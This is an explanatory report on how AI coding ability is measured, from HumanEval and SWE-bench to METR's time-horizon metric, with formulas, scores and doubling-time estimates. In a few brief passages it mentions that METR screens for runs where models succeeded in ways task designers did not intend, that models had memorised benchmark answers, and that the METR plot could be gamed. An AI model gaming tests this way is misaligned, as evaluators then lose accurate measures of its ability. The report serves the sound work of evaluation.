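# How fast AI coding ability is improving, and why benchmark results go out of date within about a year

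## What coding benchmarks test, and how quickly each was passed

Most AI systems that write and change software are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. In 2021 the best of them could write some short functions on request but failed at most. By 2026 the best could fix bugs in large, real code bases, and they completed more than 90% of the tasks in the best-known test of that skill. At this pace, a test score that was accurate for the best systems when it was published may be out of date a year later.

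Researchers track progress in AI coding with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The usual score for coding is the pass rate, the share of tasks whose solution passes the automatic tests. Each test is a short program that runs the submitted code and checks its output, and the model normally does not see the tests beforehand. Most attention goes to the scores of frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date.

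### Single functions

OpenAI released HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, in July 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced it together with Codex, a model trained on public code. Each of the 164 tasks gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per task check the result. Codex's success rate was about 90% on a function that adds one to every number in a list, 17% on one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and about 0.5% on one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

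Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-sharing website that supplied the training data, already held solutions to many existing exercises. They also found that comparing a program with a reference solution was no substitute for running it, because incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

With one try per task Codex solved 28.8%. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7%, and the older general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none. The number of tries makes a large difference here. When Codex had 100 tries at each task, and one success among them was enough, its score rose to 70.2%. To estimate such figures, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per task, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random draw of k samples contains at least one that works:

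pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A task with 20 correct samples out of 200 scores 10% with one try and about 66% with ten. Two pass rates are therefore comparable only if both models had the same number of tries.

*A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) charts the rise in one-try scores on HumanEval over the following years. But the tasks were very small. In October 2023, 27 months after HumanEval's release, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues still called it the current standard in *SWE-bench*, but objected that benchmarks like it consist mostly of "self-contained problems that can be solved in a few lines of code".

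### From a bug report to a graded patch

SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in written posts called issues. A contributor may respond with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new tests to show that the change works. If the project's maintainers accept the change and its tests, the project's history then contains a problem, a human solution and a way to check other solutions.

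Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix. They dropped every case where the software would not install or where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average code base has 438,000 lines. The average human fix changes 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

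The task sphinx-8713 comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from source code. A user reported that one of its extensions incorrectly formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on, and included the suspected code and examples that reproduced the error. Jimenez and colleagues gave this report to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such tasks, along with the full contents of the files that the human fix had changed and an example of the answer format. The input was 1,558 lines long. SWE-Llama had to reply with a patch, a file that lists which lines to delete and add.

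From there a grading program takes over:

1. It restores the project to its state just before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the tests from the human pull request, which the model has not seen.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, the program tries to repair it, and if that fails too the task scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and checks the results against two lists. One holds the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and these show whether the problem is gone. The other holds tests that passed both before and after, and these show whether the patch broke something else.

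A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. SWE-Llama's patch changed the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The human fix checks the setting first. One of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the text. That test failed, so the task counted as unsolved.

Other tasks are more straightforward. In one, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs the function on that same input and checks the answer. In either case, a pass shows only that the code does what the tests check. Jimenez and colleagues noted that code from models was often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people.

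The best score at launch was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2 model. The score was low partly because of the test's setup. The models could not search the code base, so a keyword search picked files for them. At one of the length limits Jimenez and colleagues tried, it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. The answer format was another obstacle. For 57% of the tasks, Claude 2 produced no patch that the grading program could apply, so its code was never tested.

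### Agents and scaffolds

Developers soon let models explore a project's code themselves. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools to do things such as run commands and edit files. The scaffold is the software that gives the model these tools and manages the loop of steps. Anthropic described a deliberately simple scaffold it built for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consisting of a set of instructions, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In a typical run, the model looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code and ran the script again to check the fix. That run took 12 steps, while other tasks took more than a hundred.

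The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved files and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Newer models depend less on a good scaffold, but one still raises their scores. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's own coding scaffold. The research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and text limits in February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly higher on the same benchmark, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Benchmark scores therefore reflect the model and scaffold together, and some of their rise over the years comes from better scaffolds.

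Agents had raised the top score on the full SWE-bench to 20% by August 5, 2024, ten months after the paper came out. OpenAI suspected that this score understated their ability, because some tasks had unclear descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions.

### Sixteen months from "not yet saturated" to retirement

That same month OpenAI, working with the SWE-bench team, published SWE-bench Verified. It had hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 that looked fair. The tasks are real but mostly short. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. One task is to change the web framework Django so that its login code does not query the database when there is no username, which a human developer did by adding two lines.

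OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried. The same model and scaffold had scored 16% on the original SWE-bench, about half as much.

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet Elevates Performance on SWE-bench Verified* (Ding, 2024) reported on October 31, 2024, that Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49% on the benchmark, ahead of a previous best of 45%. Anthropic said the benchmark was popular partly because it was "not yet saturated", and pointed out that no model had yet crossed 50%. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. On December 28, Anthropic's entry was ninth on the public leaderboard, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024). The third-place system ran the same Claude model in a different scaffold.

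In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that improvements on the test "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI blamed faulty tests for many of the remaining failures, and had found that models remembered some of the answers from their training data. Anthropic's remark was fair in October 2024 but badly out of date sixteen months later.

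Scores still kept rising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 95.5% for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0% for Opus 5 in July. The independent evaluator Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because performance has saturated. As of September 1, 2026, the top entry on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard is Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%.

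OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which requires larger changes across several files. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| Benchmark | What a task demands | Best score at launch | Later best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported issue in a real Python project | 1.96% (October 2023) | 20% (August 2024) | 10 |
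| SWE-bench Verified | The same, on 500 tasks that developers checked | 33.2% (August 2024) | 96.0% (July 2026) | 23 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer changes, often across several files | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 |

### Why the scores do not add up to a speed

In the table, scores rose about 7 percentage points a month on SWE-bench Pro and fewer than 3 on SWE-bench Verified. This difference doesn't show that progress has more than doubled in speed. The two tests use different tasks, and each rate is measured from the test's publication, so it depends on which models and scaffolds were available then.

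Scores on different tests also can't be compared directly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported four results for Claude Opus 5 on variants of SWE-bench: 96.0% on Verified, 89.5% on a version in nine programming languages, 79.2% on Pro and 59.4% on a version with screenshots and design drawings. Comparing last year's score on Verified with this year's score on the version with screenshots would wrongly suggest that AI had got worse at programming.

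Even within a single test, the same gain in percentage points removes a larger share of the remaining failures when the starting score is higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and its successor, Opus 5, scored 96.0%, a gain of 7.4 points that removed about two thirds of the remaining failures. Added to GPT-4o's 33.2%, the same gain would have removed only a ninth of them. The best score rose by 6 points in the six months to February 2026 and then by almost 15 in the next four. The faster rise could reflect a real jump in ability, better scaffolds, or models that had seen more of the answers, and the pass rate would look the same in each case.

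Finally, a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and fewer than one in ten of the Verified tasks would take a developer more than an hour. A system that can handle every one-hour repair and one that can also carry out a week-long project would both score near the top. To track how fast coding ability is growing, researchers need a measure that is comparable across sets of tasks and keeps rising after models have passed the old tests.

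## Measuring coding ability by the length of task an AI can finish

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring AI ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025.

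Comparing models as different in ability as GPT-2 and those from 2024 requires both very short and very long tasks. On METR's shortest tasks, GPT-2 scored 40% and the 2024 models all scored 98% or more, while GPT-3 scored zero on the longer tasks.

### From a set of tasks to one number

The original study used 170 tasks from three collections. METR wrote 66 of them for the purpose, each a single step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven were RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues gave these examples:

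| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run faster, aiming for 30 times the speed, by writing code for graphics chips |

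Each task's instructions and files supply everything a competent outsider needs, and a program scores the result. A task also has to be one piece of work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

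Next, METR measures how long people take to do the tasks. It hires software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists who average about five years' experience, and gives them the same instructions and computer environment as the AI agents. It records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicted the models' results better.

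For RE-Bench, METR used a fixed human time of eight hours, because that was how long people had to get the best score they could. A model succeeds if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then puts each model in a scaffold and runs it on every task about eight times in the original study and, more recently, six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs that succeeded in a way the task's designers did not intend, and check that the limit on how much text the model could process did not cut any runs short.

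This leaves a long list of successes and failures at different human times, and METR fits a curve through it for each model:

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. Because log₂(t) is zero for a one-minute task and goes up by one each time the task doubles in length, a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task and b is the amount they drop with each doubling. The fitting program finds the a and b that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

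To find the 50% horizon, set the log-odds to zero. Then log₂(t) = a/b, and

t = 2^(a/b)

A hypothetical model with a = 6 and b = 1 has a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. On a 16-minute task, its log-odds are 6 − 4 = 2, so its chance of success is 88%. That chance falls to 73% at 32 minutes, 27% at 128 minutes, and 12% at 256 minutes.

In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Since log₂(137) is about 7.10, a/b must be about 7.10. Finding a and b separately requires a second point on the curve. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong, listed METR's other figure for GPT-5, an 80% success rate at 25 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39, and log₂(25) is 4.64. The log-odds therefore fall from 1.39 to 0 over 2.45 doublings of task length, so b is about 0.565 and a is about 4.01.

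With these values, the curve puts GPT-5's chance of success at 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one. Its success rate falls much more gradually with task length than the invented model's. The horizon is only the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, not a point where GPT-5 suddenly stops being able to do the work.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that can be very different. METR broke down GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range around the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

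METR's data on other models show the same pattern. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, University of California, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at how often all of one AI's runs on a task ended the same way. If every run were an independent draw at the chance the curve gives, this would happen for about 60% of the sets of runs, but it happened for 83%. Running a model again on a task it has just failed will therefore help less often than a 50% success rate suggests, and someone who knows only how long a task takes a human can't tell which third it belongs to.

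In a January 2026 note for METR on common misreadings of the horizon, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, described it as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The first misreading he addressed was that the horizon is how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code quickly and have to look up less, so GPT-5 would not normally spend two hours on a task that takes a person two hours.

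Kwa also warned against assuming that AI can safely be given every task shorter than the horizon. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work AI can take on. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated, so each could take a person longer to fix. To convert a horizon into time saved, one would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and finishing the job themselves.

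The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. When METR applied its method elsewhere, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons on computer tasks that depend on reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The method may not work at all on some sets of tasks. OpenAI had models attempt paid freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and the success rate. Price ought to be a decent guide to the hours involved, and Kwa didn't know why it wasn't correlated with success.

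### Who the people are

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. METR's contractors are skilled but have never seen the code before. To test how much familiarity with the code matters, Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real problems in METR's own software to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. A maintainer took 5 minutes to fix a crash caused by a missing folder, while a contractor took 81, and both fixes got full marks. On the four problems that contractors attempted, they took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

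The AI models' success rates on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Going by the ratio between the two groups' times, a two-hour horizon for a contractor corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the project. Four problems from one code base are weak evidence for a general conversion, but they show fairly clearly that people who know a project need less time. METR advises readers to think of the horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

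Models can also fail at tasks that depend on knowledge of a project, even when both maintainers and contractors can finish them. The simplest problem for the maintainers was to write short comments in ten files, which took them less than five minutes and took a contractor 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never managed it in about 30 runs, although they had no trouble with the missing folder.

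The same difficulty arises with SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR gave four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes to its contractors, who took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Using the reviewers' estimates, Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of 50 seconds for Claude 3 Opus on SWE-bench Verified, against more than 6 minutes on METR's own tasks. For the stronger o1, the two figures were much closer, at 51 and 39 minutes respectively. Anyone who calculates a horizon from another benchmark should therefore state whose time it is based on.

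Greater skill has the opposite effect to unfamiliarity. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish METR's tasks faster than its contractors, so using their times as the baseline would lower every model's horizon.

### Failed attempts and guessed times

The people METR hired succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and only those successes count toward the human time. Kwa and colleagues justified leaving out the failures by arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, such as lacking the right expertise or getting bored. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

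Leaving out failures still biases the results. Suppose three people try a task, and one finishes in two hours while the other two give up after four. METR records two hours, though the task would probably take most people longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data with the failed attempts included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The choice of average matters somewhat less. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%.

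Because of these failures, METR's formula gives the contractors a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered this figure artificially low because so many people had quit for reasons of pay. A model with a two-hour horizon has therefore not necessarily overtaken skilled people.

For other tasks, METR has no human attempt to time, so it relies on estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a larger set of 228 tasks that METR released in January 2026. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured the human time for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts supplied the time for 29% of the whole set because no valid measurement existed.

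METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, compares these estimates with measured times where both exist. About 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the best available figure. The measurements are also noisy, with 80% of single human attempts falling within a factor of about three.

Some of these errors cancel out, but at the top of the range they probably don't. In any list of noisy guesses, the largest values are more likely to be too large than too small. A task that METR lists at 20 hours may really take 10, and a model that completes it then gets too much credit. Barry tried to correct for this for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR had put at 12 hours, and got a figure 25% to 40% lower, depending on the details. Barry added more noise, measured how the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise, and therefore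 put little weight on the exact size of the correction. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

The failed attempts and the guessed times bias the horizon estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows the net error. ErnestScribbler found that the horizon's growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### Which tasks and which curve

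The choice of tasks can change a result more than any of these factors. When METR switched from its original task set to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell 35%, and the estimate for a later version fell 57%. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, but found that this accounted for relatively little of the change.

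Single tasks carry so much weight because there are few at any given length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range where that year's frontier models had their horizons. The topics were public, so a company could improve its result by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Barry's analysis gives an idea of the possible effect. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, where that model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorization. Barry concluded that the likely reason was a few tasks that happened to suit the model.

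METR's published uncertainty ranges account for the choice of tasks. It estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa admitted to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all of their horizons. Even so, Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

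The shape of the curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When Barry changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. METR's formula makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but real models occasionally fail them. The fitting program can only account for those failures by flattening the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, which is still within METR's wide intervals.

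### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's public data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In place of log₂(t) they put a function of it:

log-odds of success = a − b·f(log₂(t))

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end. It can bend but never go down, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. All 26 AIs share the same f and b, and only a, the AI's ability, differs between them. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

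It nearly did for most of the range, but the curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take two or three minutes.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1 and that difficulty rises by 0.5 between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks but by 3 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases in human time. An AI with a horizon of 3 minutes has log-odds of −0.5 on 30-minute tasks, so it already solves 38% of them and needs only a slight improvement to reach 50%. An AI with a horizon of 30 minutes has log-odds of −3 on 5-hour tasks, so it solves 5% of them and needs a much larger improvement to reach 50%. The two jumps would look the same size on METR's chart because its vertical axis gives equal space to equal multiples of time.

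Nguyen and Fithian also concluded from the real data that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At every task length, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have much closer chances of success than their horizons suggest.

A more flexible curve will always follow the data more closely, so they also tested the spline on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group in turn from a spline fitted to the other four. The spline's predictions were better than a straight line's on all 12 measures of accuracy, and so were those of a fuller version that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for the unanimous runs. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mostly from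 the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these AIs lie outside METR's original intervals. For the most capable AIs, the straight line and the splines nearly coincide.

The reason the stretch is flat is less certain, but it may partly be how people spend their time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That adds minutes to the human time without making the task harder for a model.

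The finding can be consistent with *BRIDGE* (2026), a study from earlier in the year. *BRIDGE* inferred the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of AI models and compared it with the logarithm of the time humans take. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation, but METR's tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, and a line can fit well over that whole range while missing a bend in one part of it.

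Nguyen and Fithian found something similar when they plotted each AI's ability, the a in the formula, instead of human time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to the horizons METR had published. METR's chart therefore works well as a record of general ability on its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth it shows, but they objected to reading its vertical axis literally as minutes of human work where the curve is flat.

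The same question will come up again for longer tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had cautioned that nothing guarantees the curve will be straight beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again or become steeper, so a rise from 20 to 200 hours might be a much smaller or larger step than the rise from 2 to 20.

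## Estimating how fast the time horizon grows

METR gets its growth rate from a chart with release dates along the bottom and time horizons up the side. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height, whether the horizon goes from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace therefore traces a straight line:

log₂(H) = c + d/T

H is the horizon, d is the time since a chosen starting date, c is the value of log₂(H) on that date, and T is the doubling time. Each time d grows by T, log₂(H) goes up by one, so the horizon doubles. The fitting program finds the c and T that put the line closest to the points.

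The trend line is fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that were the best available when they were released. A small, cheap model released today may have a shorter horizon than last year's best, and including it would distort the line. Of the 14 models that METR re-measured on its enlarged task set in January 2026, 11 were frontier models at release.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. On the January tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The horizon grew 91-fold in 986 days, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days on average. METR's line, which also uses the frontier models in between, has a doubling time of 131 days.

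METR tested two alternatives to a straight line, which represents exponential growth, on models from 2019 to March 2025. In one, the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year. The other is a hyperbolic curve, in which the doublings come ever faster until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also decided against an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because the data contained no sign of a slowdown. Without one, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared a straight line with two gently accelerating curves and found that the data were compatible with all three.

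### Doubling times and yearly growth

A time horizon that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. That factor is 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months, about 7 for 4.3 months, and about 10 for 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so a difference of a month or two changes yearly growth a lot.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but had only six models to judge by. METR has since published these estimates:

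| Published | Tasks | Models from | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Original | 2019 on | 6.4 (5.3–7.3) | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Original | 2023 on | 5.4 (4.2–6.9) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | Enlarged | 2023 on | 4.3 (3.5–5.3) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Original | 2024 on | 3.6 | 10 times |
| January 2026 | Enlarged | 2024 on | 2.9 | 17 times |
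| November 2026 | New set with much longer tasks | Recent years | 3.6 (2.1–4.9) | 10 times |

METR published the January figures in days but still described the first, 196 days, as seven months. Press reports have also mixed up the periods. Newsroom America gave four months as the original chart's finding, but that figure is close to the January estimate for models since 2023.

To get the January intervals, METR repeated the whole calculation many times. Each time, it drew task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the results and shows how much the doubling time might change with a different set of tasks. The models were the same in every repeat, so the intervals do not cover chance differences in which models companies released, or when.

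The interval for November's doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, corresponds to yearly growth of anywhere from about 5 to 50 times. Over a year, a 40-hour horizon would grow to five working weeks at the low end and roughly a working year at the high end. The interval excludes the original estimate of seven months but includes January's 4.3. It is strong evidence that the horizon has been growing faster than Kwa and colleagues first estimated, but it can't show that growth sped up again during 2026.

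Estimates for single years vary even more. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days for the whole period, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. By January 2026 Thomas Kwa, in the note on misreadings for METR (2026), estimated that the time horizon had grown to about 6 times its level in the nine months since the original paper, which is 2.6 doublings of about three and a half months each. The two estimates cover overlapping parts of the same year, and a few new models were enough to shorten the estimated doubling time from about 135 days to about 105.

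### The horizons behind the line

METR has published two horizons for some models, one on the original tasks and one on the enlarged set. The dates here are when METR first added each model to its chart:

| Model | Added | Original tasks (95% interval) | Enlarged set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 min (28 min – 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min – 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min – 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min) |
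| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min – 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min – 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 h (5.3 – 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | | at least 16 h |

A time horizon should be reported with its date and task set. GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes differ by a factor of about 2.3, but they come from different task sets. When both models are measured on the same set, the increase is a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1, depending on the set. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on March 3, 2026, which affected published figures. It does not measure every release, and its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

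The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is very wide because the model had solved too much of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To find a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model usually fails. The set has so few of these that a random draw of tasks that leaves out two or three failures produces a curve that stays above 50% up to much longer task lengths. The upper limit of 66 hours is about twice the length of the longest tasks in the set, so it is an extrapolation from the curve.

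Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows why a single pair of models is a poor guide to the growth rate. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.25 in two and a half months, which would mean a doubling time of a little over two months. But the two models' intervals overlap from 5.3 to 12 hours, so the improvement could have been much smaller.

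METR gave a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's tasks. The model belongs on the chart, but nobody can use it to tell whether the line is getting steeper, because its actual time horizon could be well above the bound.

### Did growth speed up, or did the tasks change?

The January 2026 estimate of 4.3 months differs from the original estimate of seven months in two ways. It starts in 2023 instead of 2019, and it uses the enlarged task set. METR published enough figures to separate the two effects. Starting in 2023 but keeping the original tasks shortens the doubling time from 6.4 months to 5.4, and switching to the enlarged set shortens it again to 4.3. About half of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the change of tasks.

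The result is different for models since 2024. On the original tasks, starting the trend in 2024 shortens the doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.6, and enlarging the task set shortens it by only another 0.7 months. So most of the speed-up was present before METR changed the tasks. However, METR gave no confidence intervals for the figures since 2024, and they depend on fewer models.

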